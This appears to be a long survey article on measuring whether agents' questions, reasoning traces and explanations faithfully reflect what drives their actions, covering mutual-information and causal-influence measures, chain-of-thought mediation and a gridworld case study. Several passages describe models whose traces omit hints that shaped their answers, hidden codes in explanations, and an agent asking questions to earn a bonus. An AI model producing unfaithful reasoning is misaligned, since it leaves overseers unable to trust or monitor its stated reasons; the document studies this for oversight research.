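# Faithfulness of an agent's questions and explanations to the policy that drives its actions

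## What it means for an agent's talk to be faithful

Some artificial agents ask questions, write out reasoning before they act, or describe their actions afterwards. This talk is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process selecting the agent's actions.

Suppose an agent searching a set of rooms for a goal it cannot see asks "is the goal south?", is told yes, and goes north. The answer may have had no effect on the move, or the agent may be taking the long way round because the only door is in the north wall. The transcript is the same in both cases. Murphy, Mosesov and colleagues (2022) met this difficulty with their agent in *Ask Before You Act*. In some episodes it turned south after such an answer, and in others it seemed to ignore the replies.

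Many agents of this kind learn by reinforcement learning, or trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation and takes an action, and the environment returns a reward, a number that measures how well the agent is doing by the designer's standard. Training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward over time. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose an action from an observation. It is usually a neural network that gives each available action a probability, written π(a | o), the probability of action a given observation o. People can't read the reasons for an action directly from such a network, so researchers have developed methods for explaining it. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Milani, Topin and colleagues, 2022) collects dozens of them.

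The observation often leaves out part of the situation, which is called partial observability. An agent that sees one room, for example, may need to ask what is in the next. The person or program that answers is called the oracle. These terms also apply to agents built on language models, where the observation is a prompt plus whatever has happened since, and the action may be a command or a final answer.

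### Three arrangements of talk and action

The agent in the rooms has a question policy as well as an action policy. In the design of Murphy and colleagues, the question policy composes a question from the current observation and a memory of earlier steps, and the oracle replies. The action policy then receives the observation, the question, the reply and the memory, and picks a move. But the action policy doesn't have to use the reply. If the agent can earn most of the reward from the observation alone, training may leave the reply with almost no influence on its moves. An agent that earns a bonus for every well-formed question also has a reason to keep asking that is unrelated to finding the goal.

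Language-model agents commonly write a reasoning trace, also called a chain of thought or CoT, before they act. One network produces both the trace z and the action y from a prompt x, and the probability of the pair is π(z | x) × π(y | x, z). In the second factor, the action depends on x as well as on z, so the prompt can determine the action without the trace influencing it. The reader may also see something different from the trace. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish the internal computation, the raw trace, a summary of the trace and the explanation on the user's screen. Each step away from the computation can lose or distort information. For instance, a summary may drop the hedging and backtracking that would have shown how unsure the model was.

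An explanation produced after the agent has chosen its action cannot have influenced the choice. At best, it is an accurate report. Often a separate model writes it, and Milani and colleagues describe systems like this that were trained on pairs of actions and human explanations. Such a model learns what a person would say about an action, which it can do well without any information about why the policy chose that action.

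### Faithfulness and plausibility

In the standard definition, from Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020), faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects the reasoning process behind a model's decision. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either property without the other. For example, a separately trained text generator can produce plausible explanations with no guarantee that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation for the program's real reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, since it gives the judge no cause for suspicion.

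People who rate explanations by reading them are judging plausibility. They can't judge faithfulness this way, because if they already knew how the model reasoned, they wouldn't need an explanation. Nor can evaluators score explanations against the correct answers to the task, since a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to ask how faithful a method is, and for which models and inputs, instead of treating faithfulness as yes or no. An explanation is simpler than the process it describes, so it leaves something out, and a determined critic will always find a case where the two differ. *Lie to Me* (2026) applies this view to reasoning traces, whose faithfulness varies with the model, the task and the structure of the reasoning.

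Recent definitions keep the core of this one. *Learning to Be Monitored* (2026) defines faithfulness as how closely a trace reflects the factors that shaped the answer. Li and colleagues require that the network's internal activity encode the content of a reasoning step and that this encoding causally contribute to the output. On their account, faithfulness is a relation between a text and a computation, so reading the text alone cannot establish it. Researchers have to look inside the network or, as in *Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (2026), infer faithfulness from how the model behaves.

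### What a faithful question requires

These definitions suit explanations better than questions. A question such as "Is the goal south?" describes no reasoning that could be compared with the agent's computation. But anyone who hears it will assume that the agent doesn't know whether the goal is south and that the answer will affect what it does. A question is faithful if both assumptions are true and the agent asks because the answer bears on its choice.

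Decision theory has a precise account of when an answer bears on a choice. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, use it to decide when a language-model agent should interrupt its user. Let V(b) be the result the agent can expect from its best action, given its present beliefs b. For each possible answer y, let V(b | y) be the result it could expect after updating its beliefs on that answer. The value of the question q is the average of the second quantity, weighted by how likely each answer is, minus the first:

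VoI(q) = Σ p(y) · V(b | y) − V(b)

The agent should ask only if it expects to gain more from the answer than it loses by asking. If the goal is equally likely to be north or south, the agent has one try, and success is worth 1, then acting at once is worth 0.5 and acting on a truthful answer is worth 1, so the question is worth 0.5. If the goal is already in view, both values are 1 and the question is worth nothing. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives the general rule that a question has no information value if its answer doesn't change the agent's beliefs, its permissions, or the value of its later actions.

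A fact can greatly affect how well a plan turns out without changing which plan is best. In *From Questions to Decisions*, Tang, Fan and colleagues (2026) built 43 planning tasks in which a human or simulated operator knows facts that the agent does not, and used optimisation software to work out which of those facts change the best plan. In a task about blending candy, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but does not change the best recipe, so there is no point in asking about it. The true price of maltose does change the recipe. Many of the facts that change the plan have a look-alike that does not. In one transport task, for example, a 10:00 return time for vehicle 1 changes the routes, but a 10:40 return time for vehicle 2 does not. Four leading language models uncovered 39–52% of the facts that changed the plan and 32–41% of the look-alikes.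 Some of the wasted questions may have been reasonable, since the software had access to the hidden facts and the agent had to guess. Even so, the difference between the two rates is small for agents whose questions are supposed to serve their plans.

A question can also be worth asking and still come from habit. The "because" in the requirement is a causal claim, which we can test by checking whether the agent stops asking when it no longer needs to. In *Learning Through Dialogue Interactions by Asking Questions*, Li, Miller and colleagues (2016) trained a film-quiz program with one network for deciding whether to ask for help and another for the final answer. The program gained 1 point for a right answer, lost 1 for a wrong one, and lost between 0 and 2 for asking. In a task where the quiz questions could contain misspelled words, versions of the program that received clean text did not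 ask for clarification. Versions that received the garbled text always asked when the penalty for asking was low, and asked less as it rose. We would expect this pattern if need drives the questions.

The other half of the requirement is that the agent's actions depend on the reply. Researchers who study communicating agents call it positive listening when an agent behaves differently because of a message it received. Positive signalling is weaker, requiring only that the agent's messages be statistically related to what it observes or does. An agent is listening if a different answer would have led to a different action, even if the answer it received confirmed its plan and changed nothing. The direct way to check is to intervene. In the opening example, a researcher could return the agent to the same moment, replace the yes with a no, and hold everything else fixed. If the agent still goes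 north, the reply made no difference to that step. But an agent with a memory can store an answer and act on it several moves later, so the comparison has to run past the next move. Murphy and colleagues could not rule out such a delayed effect in their agent.

An agent can meet either half of the requirement and fail the other. *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (Kottur, Moura and colleagues, 2017) describes a guessing game in which one program had to find out two properties of a hidden object, such as its colour and shape, by questioning a second program that could see it. There were 64 possible objects, and each program could use 64 symbols with no preset meaning. The answering program mostly ignored the questions and sent a two-symbol code for the whole object. The questioner clearly used the replies, since the pair guessed almost perfectly on the objects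 they had trained on, but its questions contributed nothing to that success.

### Shared meaning

The symbols in that game were obviously a private code. An agent can also use ordinary words as a private code, and readers may not notice. Faithful talk of any kind therefore also requires that the words mean the same thing to the agent as they do to a reader.

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, trained a speaker program to describe one of two pictures so that a listener program could pick it out. In one experiment the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the right picture, so every message was fluent and true. After the two programs had trained together and adjusted how they processed images, the listener program chose correctly 96% of the time and human listeners 88%. One message was "Mike has a hat",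 but Mike had a hat in both pictures, so a person could only guess. The listener program still chose correctly. The sentence had apparently gained some extra meaning for the two programs, perhaps the colour of the hat or the brightness of the image. Lazaridou and colleagues call this pragmatic drift and consider it the hardest kind of drift to detect automatically.

Explanations are open to the same problem, as Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, a follow-up to their standard definition of faithfulness. They examined classifiers in which one component highlights some words of a text and another classifies the text from those words alone. Researchers had accepted such highlights as faithful because the second component receives nothing else. But the first component could choose the label itself and encode it in the highlights,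 for example by marking the start of the text for one label and the end for the other. A test that used only the positions of the highlights predicted one model's labels for film reviews 69% of the time, where chance was 50%. This shows that such a code was available, not that the model used it. Jacovi and Goldberg call such cases Trojan explanations and conclude that an explanation must be faithful and must also work in the way its reader supposes. Whether shared meaning should be part of the definition of faithfulness or a separate requirement is partly a matter of taste, but a reader who doesn't know the code is misled either way.

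Reasoning traces can drift in this way because developers often reward language models only for the final answer. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, prove that such training sets no limit on how far a trace's wording can move from human usage, whereas training a model to imitate a fixed set of examples does. In their example, a small model trained on school arithmetic wrote about the cost of the dog when the problem concerned the cost of grooming it. The proof shows only what the training permits, so how far a given model drifts has to be measured. They also found that separate training runs produced different language habits, even with the same starting model and data, so a reader who has learned to interpret one model's traces cannot assume they can interpret another's.

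### Usefulness, truth and the reasons to care

Talk can be useful without being faithful. Kottur's programs won their game with questions that had no bearing on the answers, and Murphy and colleagues' agent did better than one that could not ask questions, even when its oracle replied at random. For explanations, Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a program that highlights random content words when its answer is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users make better decisions because the odd highlights make them cautious, although the highlighted text played no part in the program's reasoning. Faithful talk can also do harm. An agent with a mistaken oracle may do worse the more closely it follows the answers, even though its questions are faithful.

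Faithfulness is also separate from truth about the world. Suppose a robot reports that it stopped because a person was in its path, but the "person" was a coat on a stand. If the robot's vision system registered a person and this caused the stop, the report is faithful even though nobody was there. In a 2026 study by Li and colleagues, a model asked to look for security holes in a program made a real factual error. It claimed that null characters embedded in the input would make the program write past the end of its memory, which is impossible with the functions in question. A panel of three language models accepted the analysis, but human reviewers rejected it. The reviewers established that the claim was false, but not whether the model had reached its verdict by that reasoning.

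Jacovi and Goldberg point out that a developer can use highlights to tell whether a model looked at the wrong part of a text or drew the wrong conclusion from the right part. These faults need different repairs, and an unfaithful highlight leads the developer to the wrong one. Milani and colleagues warn that plausible rationalisations can also mislead users by raising their trust in an agent when nothing in its decision process justifies it.

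A person or program that reads an agent's reasoning to catch unwanted behaviour needs that reasoning to be faithful, but must also be able to detect the behaviour from the text, a property known as monitorability. The security study by Li and colleagues shows that faithfulness does not guarantee monitorability. When they altered an internal signal associated with one of the model's reasoning steps, some of its verdicts changed, which is partial evidence that the step mattered. Yet the panel of language models, which was given the correct answer, matched the human reviewers' grades on only 42% of the analyses. Giving every analysis the most common grade would have matched 53%. Reasoning can also appear faithful while leaving out a factor that was key to the answer, as *Lie to Me* notes.

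## How dependence between talk and action is measured

Suppose a goal is equally likely to be to an agent's left or right. The agent asks "goal is left?", a truthful oracle answers yes or no, and the agent makes one move. Agent A cannot see the goal and follows the answer 90% of the time. Agent B also cannot see the goal, but ignores the answer and guesses. Agent C sees the goal, ignores the answer and goes to the goal 90% of the time. All three ask the question in every episode, but only A uses the answer. A measure of whether an agent acts on the answers it gets should therefore separate A from the other two.

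Most of the available measures come from research on emergent communication, in which programs learn to exchange messages that have no preset meaning. Lowe, Foerster and colleagues (2019), in *On the Pitfalls of Measuring Emergent Communication*, reviewed the measures then in use and found that most of them concerned the speaker and ignored the listener. They gave formal definitions of positive signalling and positive listening. For signalling, the sequence of an agent's messages must be statistically dependent on the sequence of its observations or of its actions. An agent with policy π shows positive listening if another agent can send it at least one message m for which

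‖π(o, m) − π(o, 0)‖ > 0

Here o is the agent's observation, 0 stands for silence, and the double bars denote the distance between the agent's expected trajectories, or whole courses of behaviour, in the two cases.

In the example, the oracle signals, because its answer depends on where the goal is. A listens, but B and C do not. The definitions are loose, as Lowe and colleagues acknowledge, and almost any agent that can receive messages will meet them to some degree. Because the test for listening compares a message with silence, it would also count an agent that went left on hearing any reply, even if yes and no had the same effect on it. *Learning to Communicate with Strangers via Channel Randomisation Methods* (Cope and Schoots, 2021) offers a stricter version, which counts how many other messages would have changed the agent's response. For a yes-or-no question, this means comparing yes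 with no.

### Mutual information

The usual measure of statistical dependence is mutual information, which is the average amount by which learning one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a message M and an action A it is

I(M; A) = Σ p(m, a) · log [ p(m, a) / (p(m) · p(a)) ]

The sum runs over every pair of message and action. The numerator is how often the pair occurs, and the denominator is how often it would occur if messages and actions were unrelated. If they are unrelated, every fraction equals 1, so every logarithm and the total are 0. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit, and one bit is the information needed to choose between two equally likely options.

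Agent A hears yes and goes left in 45% of episodes, and hears no and goes right in another 45%. The two mismatched pairs occur in 5% of episodes each. If answers and moves were unrelated, each of the four pairs would occur 25% of the time. The mutual information between answer and action is therefore

2 × 0.45 × log₂(0.45 / 0.25) + 2 × 0.05 × log₂(0.05 / 0.25) ≈ 0.53 bits

For B, each pair does occur 25% of the time, so the result is zero. C goes to the goal 90% of the time, and because the oracle is truthful, C's move also matches the answer 90% of the time. C therefore has the same four frequencies as A and the same result, 0.53 bits. The transcripts of A and C contain the same questions, answers and moves in the same proportions, so no statistic computed from them can separate the two agents.

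Recording the goal's location would not help tell A and C apart, because a truthful oracle always gives the same answer for a given location. An oracle that gave a wrong answer at random one time in five would be more informative, since A would mostly follow the wrong answers and C would mostly go to the goal anyway.

The mutual information between the question and the action is zero for all three agents because the question never varies. Mutual information cannot exceed the uncertainty, or entropy, of either quantity. *LangForce* (2026) applies this bound to robots that learn from examples in which the scene already determines the instruction, so the instruction adds no information about the action beyond what the scene provides. When mutual information is zero because the words don't vary, it is not evidence that the words have no effect. Agent A always asks the same question, but it relies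 on the answer and gets it only by asking.

Speaker consistency is the mutual information between an agent's own message and its own next action. Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues (2018), in *Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, used a version rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The version that Lowe and colleagues used is the plain formula:

SC = Σ p(m, a) · log [ p(m, a) / (p(m) · p(a)) ]

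where m is now what the agent says and a is what the same agent does next. The three agents all score zero, again because they always ask the same thing. But suppose B picked a side first, asked about that side ("goal is left?" or "goal is right?"), and then went there whatever the oracle replied. Its speaker consistency would be 1 bit, the most that two options allow. To someone reading the transcript, B might look like a careful agent that checks its plan before acting, when it is only announcing its plan in the form of a question.

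Jaques and colleagues also measured instantaneous coordination, the mutual information between one agent's message and another agent's next action. The 0.53 bits between answer and move is one such measurement. This measure can miss listening because it pools all episodes. Lowe and colleagues imagine a player that always announces its move truthfully and a partner that picks the best response. If the payoffs change at random from game to game, each action is the best response to a given announcement equally often, so the score is zero. They still list a high score as sufficient evidence of listening. Agent C is a counterexample, because the location of the goal determines both the answer it hears and the move it prefers.

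### Causal influence

Flipping the oracle's answer distinguishes A from C. If the goal is on the left and a researcher replaces the oracle's yes with a no, A's chance of going left drops from 0.9 to 0.1, while C's stays at 0.9 and B's at 0.5.

Lowe and colleagues turned this intervention into a measure, the causal influence of communication, or CIC. In each test game, the researcher feeds the listener every message the speaker could have sent and notes the listener's action probabilities each time. With π₁ for the listener's policy, π₂ for the speaker's, and o₁ and o₂ for what each of them observes, the joint probability of a message and an action in that game is

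p(a, m) = π₁(a | o₁, m) · π₂(m | o₂)

These probabilities go into the formula for mutual information, and the CIC is the average of the results over all games:

CIC = average over games of Σ p(a, m) · log [ p(a, m) / (p(a) · p(m)) ]

Unlike instantaneous coordination, this measure is calculated within one game at a time. The researcher tries each message in the same situation, so the goal's location cannot create a false link between message and action. Jaques and colleagues developed a closely related measure at the same time. They score a message by how far it shifts the listener's action probabilities from their average over the alternative messages. Averaged over those messages, this score is also a mutual information.

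The second factor, π₂(m | o₂), can hide dependence because it weights each message by how likely the speaker was to send it. When the goal is on the left, a truthful oracle always says "yes", so the "no" that would reveal A's dependence gets a weight of zero. The formula then gives A a CIC of zero, the same as B and C. A researcher studying question-asking agents should therefore choose the weights instead of taking them from the oracle. With equal weights on "yes" and "no", A scores 0.53 bits, while B and C score zero.

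### Signalling without listening in matrix games

Lowe and colleagues tested these measures on pairs of agents playing matrix games, in which tables give each player's payoff for every combination of moves. Both agents could see both tables, and their interests partly overlapped and partly conflicted. One agent, chosen at random, sent a message, the other replied, and then both moved at once. Each player had two, four or eight moves, with four, six or ten possible messages, and sending a message carried no penalty.

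When the payoffs stayed the same from round to round, the agents did not learn to communicate. Lowe and colleagues then drew new payoffs at random for every round, which made each agent's next move harder for the other to predict. The messages then carried information about the sender's next move. Speaker consistency rose to between 0.20 and 0.54 (in natural-log units, where one bit is 0.69), while random messages scored at most 0.016. A plot of the learned policies for the smallest game also showed one agent clearly signalling its next move. From these results, an observer could reasonably have concluded that the agents were telling each other their plans.

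But the messages had almost no effect on the agents that received them. In the CIC figures that Lowe and colleagues report, the floor, which indicates no influence, is the natural logarithm of the number of messages rather than zero. With four messages, it is 1.386. Average CIC was 1.408 in the two-move games, 1.797 in the four-move games (floor 1.792) and 2.303 in the eight-move games (floor 2.303). CIC was within 2% of the floor in 89% of the two-move games, 98% of the four-move games and 99.9% of the eight-move games.

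To find out where the signalling came from, Lowe and colleagues trained further pairs under altered conditions. In one condition, each agent received random symbols in place of its partner's messages throughout training, so no message could possibly have been useful. The speaker consistency of the messages that the agents sent was:

| Condition | 2 moves | 4 moves | 8 moves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.202 | 0.510 | 0.541 |
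| Received messages replaced with random ones | 0.198 | 0.487 | 0.597 |
| Message output left untrained | 0.171 | 0.428 | 0.686 |
| Separate networks for messages and moves | 0.028 | 0.124 | 0.020 |

Scrambling the messages made no clear difference to speaker consistency or to reward. In the two-move games, for example, the agents earned 1.43 per round with real messages and 1.42 with scrambled ones. Only using separate networks for messages and moves removed most of the signalling. In the ordinary design, both came from the same hidden layers. Training made those layers respond differently to situations that called for different moves, so any message computed from them was likely to vary with the move, even if the message's own output layer had learned nothing.

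The agents also had little reason to use each other's messages. Lowe and colleagues trained a separate network to predict an agent's move, and it did about as well without that agent's message as with it, because the payoff tables already contained the information. In this respect the agents were like C, which can already see what the oracle would tell it. Lowe and colleagues saw the same pattern when they switched to another training algorithm and gave the agents a memory of the last five rounds.

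Lowe and colleagues studied tiny networks playing artificial games, and they do not claim that the fault is common. They do expect that it could arise wherever messages and actions share layers, as they often do. An agent's question may therefore predict its next move only because its question policy and action policy share weights.

### What an answer is worth

An answer can change what an agent does without helping it. The help can be measured by how much the answers raise the agent's average reward, where reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. Agent A averages 0.9 when it hears the answers and 0.5 when it can only guess, so the answers are worth 0.4 to it. B averages 0.5 and C averages 0.9 whether or not they hear the answers, so the answers are worth nothing to them.

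Replacing the true answers with random ones also lowers A's reward by 0.4, because a random answer is right half the time and the reward becomes 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. If the answers were always false, the reward would fall by 0.8, to 0.1. The loss therefore depends on how the researcher corrupts the answers as well as on how much the agent relies on them.

These figures are the value that each agent gets, which can be less than the value on offer. By the value-of-information formula, a truthful answer offers 0.5 to any agent that can't see the goal. A gets 0.4 and B gets 0. *Biases for Emergent Communication in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Eccles, Bachrach and colleagues, 2019) calculates the value on offer during training as the reward of the best possible listener with messages minus the reward of the best possible listener without them. In the paper's task, a speaker and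 a listener each saw a different handwritten digit, and the listener had to name the sum. Under ordinary training, the value on offer stayed low throughout, and the pair's reward stayed at 0.1, which is what a listener can earn from its own digit alone. The listener would not have been to blame for a low listening score, because the messages it received contained almost no useful information.

Messages can even have a strong influence on an agent's actions and lower its reward. An agent that did the reverse of each answer 90% of the time would have the same 0.53 bits as A, and the same sensitivity to a flipped answer, but it would earn 0.1 where a guesser earns 0.5. Eccles and colleagues point out that most ways of making actions depend on messages do harm. But Jaques and colleagues found that agents more influenced by other agents' messages also earned more, with correlations of 0.67 in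 one apple-gathering game and 0.34 in another. Their agents' moves were trained on game reward alone, so the agents had no incentive to follow useless messages. The correlation could also arise if some training settings produced agents that were better at everything, including listening.

### Answers stored in memory

If the agents must take three steps down a corridor after the answer before they can turn, A's next action is a step forward whether the answer is yes or no. A test of only the next action detects no influence, even though the answer determines which way A turns three steps later.

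The measures of Jaques and colleagues have this limitation, which they acknowledge, because they cover only two consecutive steps. Their calculation also holds the listener's memory fixed to isolate the effect of the latest message. This is the right way to isolate that effect, but it hides the effect of any earlier message that the memory contains. In their games, influence rose above its mean in fewer than 10% of time steps, so averaging over a whole episode could also hide a few moments of real listening among many steps in which the messages didn't matter.

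Comparing whole trajectories fixes this. The researcher returns A to the moment of the answer and runs the episode to its end many times with a yes and many times with a no. A ends up on the left in 90% of the yes runs and 10% of the no runs. C, with the goal on the left, ends up there in 90% of both. The definition of positive listening already compares trajectories, and Lowe and colleagues suggest doing the same for CIC in longer tasks, using a sample of messages and a limited number of steps to reduce computation.

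Cope and Schoots show that the shorter test is enough when an agent has no memory, because a message can then change its later behaviour only by changing its next action. They treat memory as a "mental state" that the agent sends to itself, so writing to memory counts as part of the action. By this definition, A reacts to the answer at once, because it stores something different even though it takes the same step forward. A researcher who can read the agent's memory could detect this without waiting for the turn, but would still have to run the episode to learn whether the stored difference ever affects a move.

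Eccles and colleagues extended CIC to cover delayed use without rerunning episodes. Let x be everything the agent has seen, done and heard up to a given step, and x′ the same history with the messages taken out. Their measure is the drop in uncertainty about the next action a when the messages are put back:

CIC = H(a | x′) − H(a | x)

The estimate comes from training a second policy to predict the agent's action from x′ and measuring how far its predictions are from the real policy's. At the end of the corridor, the score is 0.53 bits for A and zero for C. But the score measures how much the messages help predict the action beyond the rest of the history, which is not quite the same as how much they affect it. If A could also see the goal but still steered by the oracle's answer, the second policy could predict A's turns from the goal's location and the score would be zero, even though flipping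 the answer would still make A turn the other way.

Eccles and colleagues also intervened directly on the messages. In a game called Treasure Hunt, one agent could see which tunnel held a treasure but could not reach it, and its partner could reach the treasure but had to search for it. They used a trained pair in which one of the five available symbols usually meant that the treasure was in the rightmost tunnel. After 100 steps, they replaced the real messages with a continuous stream of that symbol. The partner reached that tunnel in 36 steps on average, compared with 101 when the messages were left alone. This is strong evidence that the symbol could steer the partner toward the tunnel it usually indicated. It doesn't show how much the partner depended on ordinary messages, which were less repetitive.

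### Causal mediation in reasoning traces

When an agent reasons in writing, what it has been told can affect its action directly or through the reasoning trace. Causal mediation analysis is a statistical method for measuring these two effects separately.

Let x be a prompt in which the oracle has said yes, and z the trace the agent writes after it. Let x* and z* be the prompt and the trace when the oracle has said no. The direct effect of the answer is the change in the action when the prompt changes and the trace stays the same:

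direct effect = p(left | x, z) − p(left | x*, z)

The indirect effect is the change when the prompt stays the same and the trace is swapped:

indirect effect = p(left | x, z) − p(left | x, z*)

Two hypothetical versions of A write a trace before they move, and both go left 90% of the time after a yes and 10% after a no. The first bases its move only on the trace, so its indirect effect is 0.8 and its direct effect is zero. The second bases its move only on the oracle's answer, so its direct effect is 0.8 and its indirect effect is zero. Flipping the answer without holding the trace fixed would not distinguish them, because the trace would change along with the answer.

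Paul, West and colleagues (2024), in *Making Reasoning Matter*, applied the method to twelve language models, now several generations old. One of their questions was whether the god Poseidon is similar to Vulcan. The model's reasoning was that one is a sea god and the other a fire god. They changed the question to ask about Neptune, collected the reasoning for that version (both are sea gods), and gave it to the model with the original question about Vulcan. They measured each effect as a loss of accuracy. On school arithmetic, swapping the reasoning lowered ChatGPT's accuracy by 56 percentage points and swapping the problem lowered it by 1, so nearly all of the effect went through the reasoning. For GPT-4, swapping the reasoning lowered accuracy by 21 points and swapping the problem lowered it by 30.

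GPT-4 changed its answer only 30% of the time when it received altered reasoning, which Paul and colleagues take as a sign of unfaithfulness. But if the question is about Vulcan and the altered reasoning is about Neptune, the model may detect the mistake and correct it. It would then still be using the reasoning, but checking it for errors, which the test doesn't account for.

Mediation can also show that a trace affects the answer even when it omits an important influence. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a particular option, and looked at traces that did not mention the hint. To measure the indirect effect, they gave the model the question without the hint but with the trace it had written after seeing the hint. The chance of the hinted option still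 rose for all three small models and all three sets of questions in their main experiment, so the hint had influenced the answer through the trace without being mentioned in it. When the hint was a line of metadata that gave the answer outright, the direct effect was generally larger than the indirect effect. However, the language model they used to check whether traces mentioned the hint detected only 31% of the mentions that human annotators found, so some of the traces classed as omitting the hint may have mentioned it.

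The two effects need not add up to the total effect. Suppose an agent goes left if either the prompt or the trace points left, and both do. Changing only one of them has no effect, so both measures are zero, yet changing both together changes the agent's direction. Researchers should therefore measure the total effect as well. In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026) set a stricter standard for driving models, which requires all of the influence to pass through the trace. They prove that a consistent trace is necessary but not sufficient to meet this standard.

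### What each measure can and cannot show

For the three agents, with the CIC calculated on equal weights, the measures come out as follows:

| Measure | A | B | C | A score above zero shows that | A zero is compatible with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information, question and move | 0 | 0 | 0 | the question predicts the move | a fixed question that brings a useful answer |
| Mutual information, answer and move | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0.53 bits | the answer predicts the move | listening that varies with the situation |
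| CIC on the next move | 0.53 bits | 0 | 0 | the answer changes the next move | use of the answer later on |
| Change in where the agent ends up after a flipped answer | 0.8 | 0 | 0 | the answer changes the outcome | a reaction to getting any reply at all |
| Reward lost without the answer | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | the answer helps | influence that hurts as often as it helps |

Researchers often remove the messages and see whether performance drops. A drop does not prove that the messages were useful. Lowe and colleagues warn that a network may fail when its message input goes blank, even if the messages were useless, because it was never trained on blank input. Lazaridou and Baroni (2020), in *Emergent Multi-Agent Communication in the Deep Learning Era*, add that the extra network capacity from a message channel can help an agent learn even if it communicates nothing. An unchanged score is also ambiguous.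 *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (2026) examined language-model agents that exchange internal signals instead of words, and found that similar overall effects can result from components that work against each other. For example, the content of a message might help an agent while the presence of extra input distracts it.

Inspecting the network's weights can show that an agent ignores messages, but not that it uses them. If all the weights on the message input are zero, messages can't affect the agent's actions. But in the matrix games these weights were about as large as those on the payoffs, and the messages still had almost no effect.

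Changing the words of a message can miss information that agents send by other means. Lazaridou and Baroni describe agents that communicated through the number of turns they took before ending a game, regardless of what they said. Swapping words would not have affected that code. An intervention can also create a situation that never came up in training. The oracle was always truthful in training, so C has never seen the goal on one side while the oracle said it was on the other. If C hesitated or turned around when a researcher flipped the answer, it might be reacting to the unfamiliar situation rather than showing how it ordinarily relies on the oracle. Occasional wrong answers during training would make the test fairer, but they would also teach C to rely on the oracle less.

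None of these tests on the reply shows why the agent asked, so a researcher still has to check whether A stops asking once it can see the goal.

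## A gridworld agent that kept asking about the green goal

The opening example is an early case in which researchers both read an agent's dialogues and corrupted the answers it received. When Murphy and colleagues made the answers random, the agent scored lower but kept most of its advantage over one that asked nothing.

### The rooms and the oracle

The agent lived in MiniGrid, a collection of small worlds made of square tiles. In the version used here, which the Farama Foundation's *Multi Room* page documents, doors connect a series of rooms and a green goal square lies in the last one. The agent can turn left, turn right, step forward or open a door, and it sees only part of the grid. If it reaches the goal it earns

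reward = 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed)

and if it runs out of time it earns nothing. With 100 steps allowed, reaching the goal in 20 is worth 0.82.

Murphy and colleagues trained the agent in two small rooms and tested it in four slightly larger ones. Every episode had a new layout and new door colours, so the agent could not memorise a route.

At each step, before it moves, the agent sends a question to an oracle that can see the whole grid. The question is really a statement for the oracle to confirm or deny, such as "red door is closed" or "green goal is north". The grammar allows a noun, with or without an adjective, followed by a verb and then a state or a direction. The oracle has four possible replies, and during training each carried its own reward:

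| Reply | When the oracle gives it | Reward in training |
|---|---|---|
| True | the statement picks out one object in the grid and is correct | +0.2 |
| False | the statement picks out one object in the grid and is incorrect | +0.2 |
| Undefined | the statement is grammatical but does not pick out exactly one object | 0 |
| Syntax error | the statement breaks the grammar | −0.2 |

The agent received the same reward whether the reply to its question was true or false, because either reply gave it information. In the test rooms, it no longer received a reward for a valid question but still lost reward for a syntax error.

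### Two policies and a shared memory

The question policy is a small language model that writes each question word by word. Murphy and colleagues first trained it on every sentence the grammar allows, so it could already write well-formed questions when the agent entered the rooms. The action policy receives the question, the reply and the question policy's internal state at the end of writing. The memory is a recurrent network that takes in the view, question, reply and action at every step.

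The agent can change what it asks but cannot stay silent, so researchers cannot check whether it stops asking once it has the information it needs. They could check this with the film-quiz program.

Training adjusted the two policies by different rules. The action policy learned only from the reward for reaching the goal. For the question policy, training made each question more or less likely in proportion to

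0.25 × (reward for the question) + (reward the agent went on to earn in the rooms)

with a further bonus, weighted at 0.2, for keeping the questions varied. The second term was meant to favour questions whose answers helped. Both sets of adjustments also flowed back into the vision network and the memory, which the two policies share. What the agent learned about asking could therefore change how it saw the rooms, whether or not the answers were any use to it.

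### What the dialogues showed

Murphy and colleagues read the dialogues from the test rooms and found that most of the agent's questions were about the green goal. They do not report how often the agent turned the way an answer implied, or how often it seemed to ignore the reply.

Neither pattern is easy to interpret. The agent moves by turning and stepping, so if it faces north and learns that the goal is south, it must turn twice before it can set off, and its next action is only a turn to the east or west. The goal is also in the last room, and the way there may begin with a door on the opposite side. When the agent did turn as the answer implied, it might have been turning toward a door it had already seen.

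The repetition is ambiguous too. Unlike the colour of a toy, the direction of the goal changes as the agent moves, so asking again can tell the agent that it has gone past the goal. This reason no longer applies in the last room once the goal is in view, but the agent still had to ask something, and a question about the goal still earned the bonus in training.

### Why the goal was a safe thing to ask about

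The bonus rewarded the agent for naming something that existed, and the green goal was the easiest such thing to name because it was in every episode. A question about it earned 0.2 every time, whatever the answer was and whatever the agent did next. The two training rooms shared a single door whose colour varied, so an agent that asked about a door and named a colour without looking would often get "undefined" and earn nothing. If it guessed among five equally likely colours, it would earn 0.04 per question on average.

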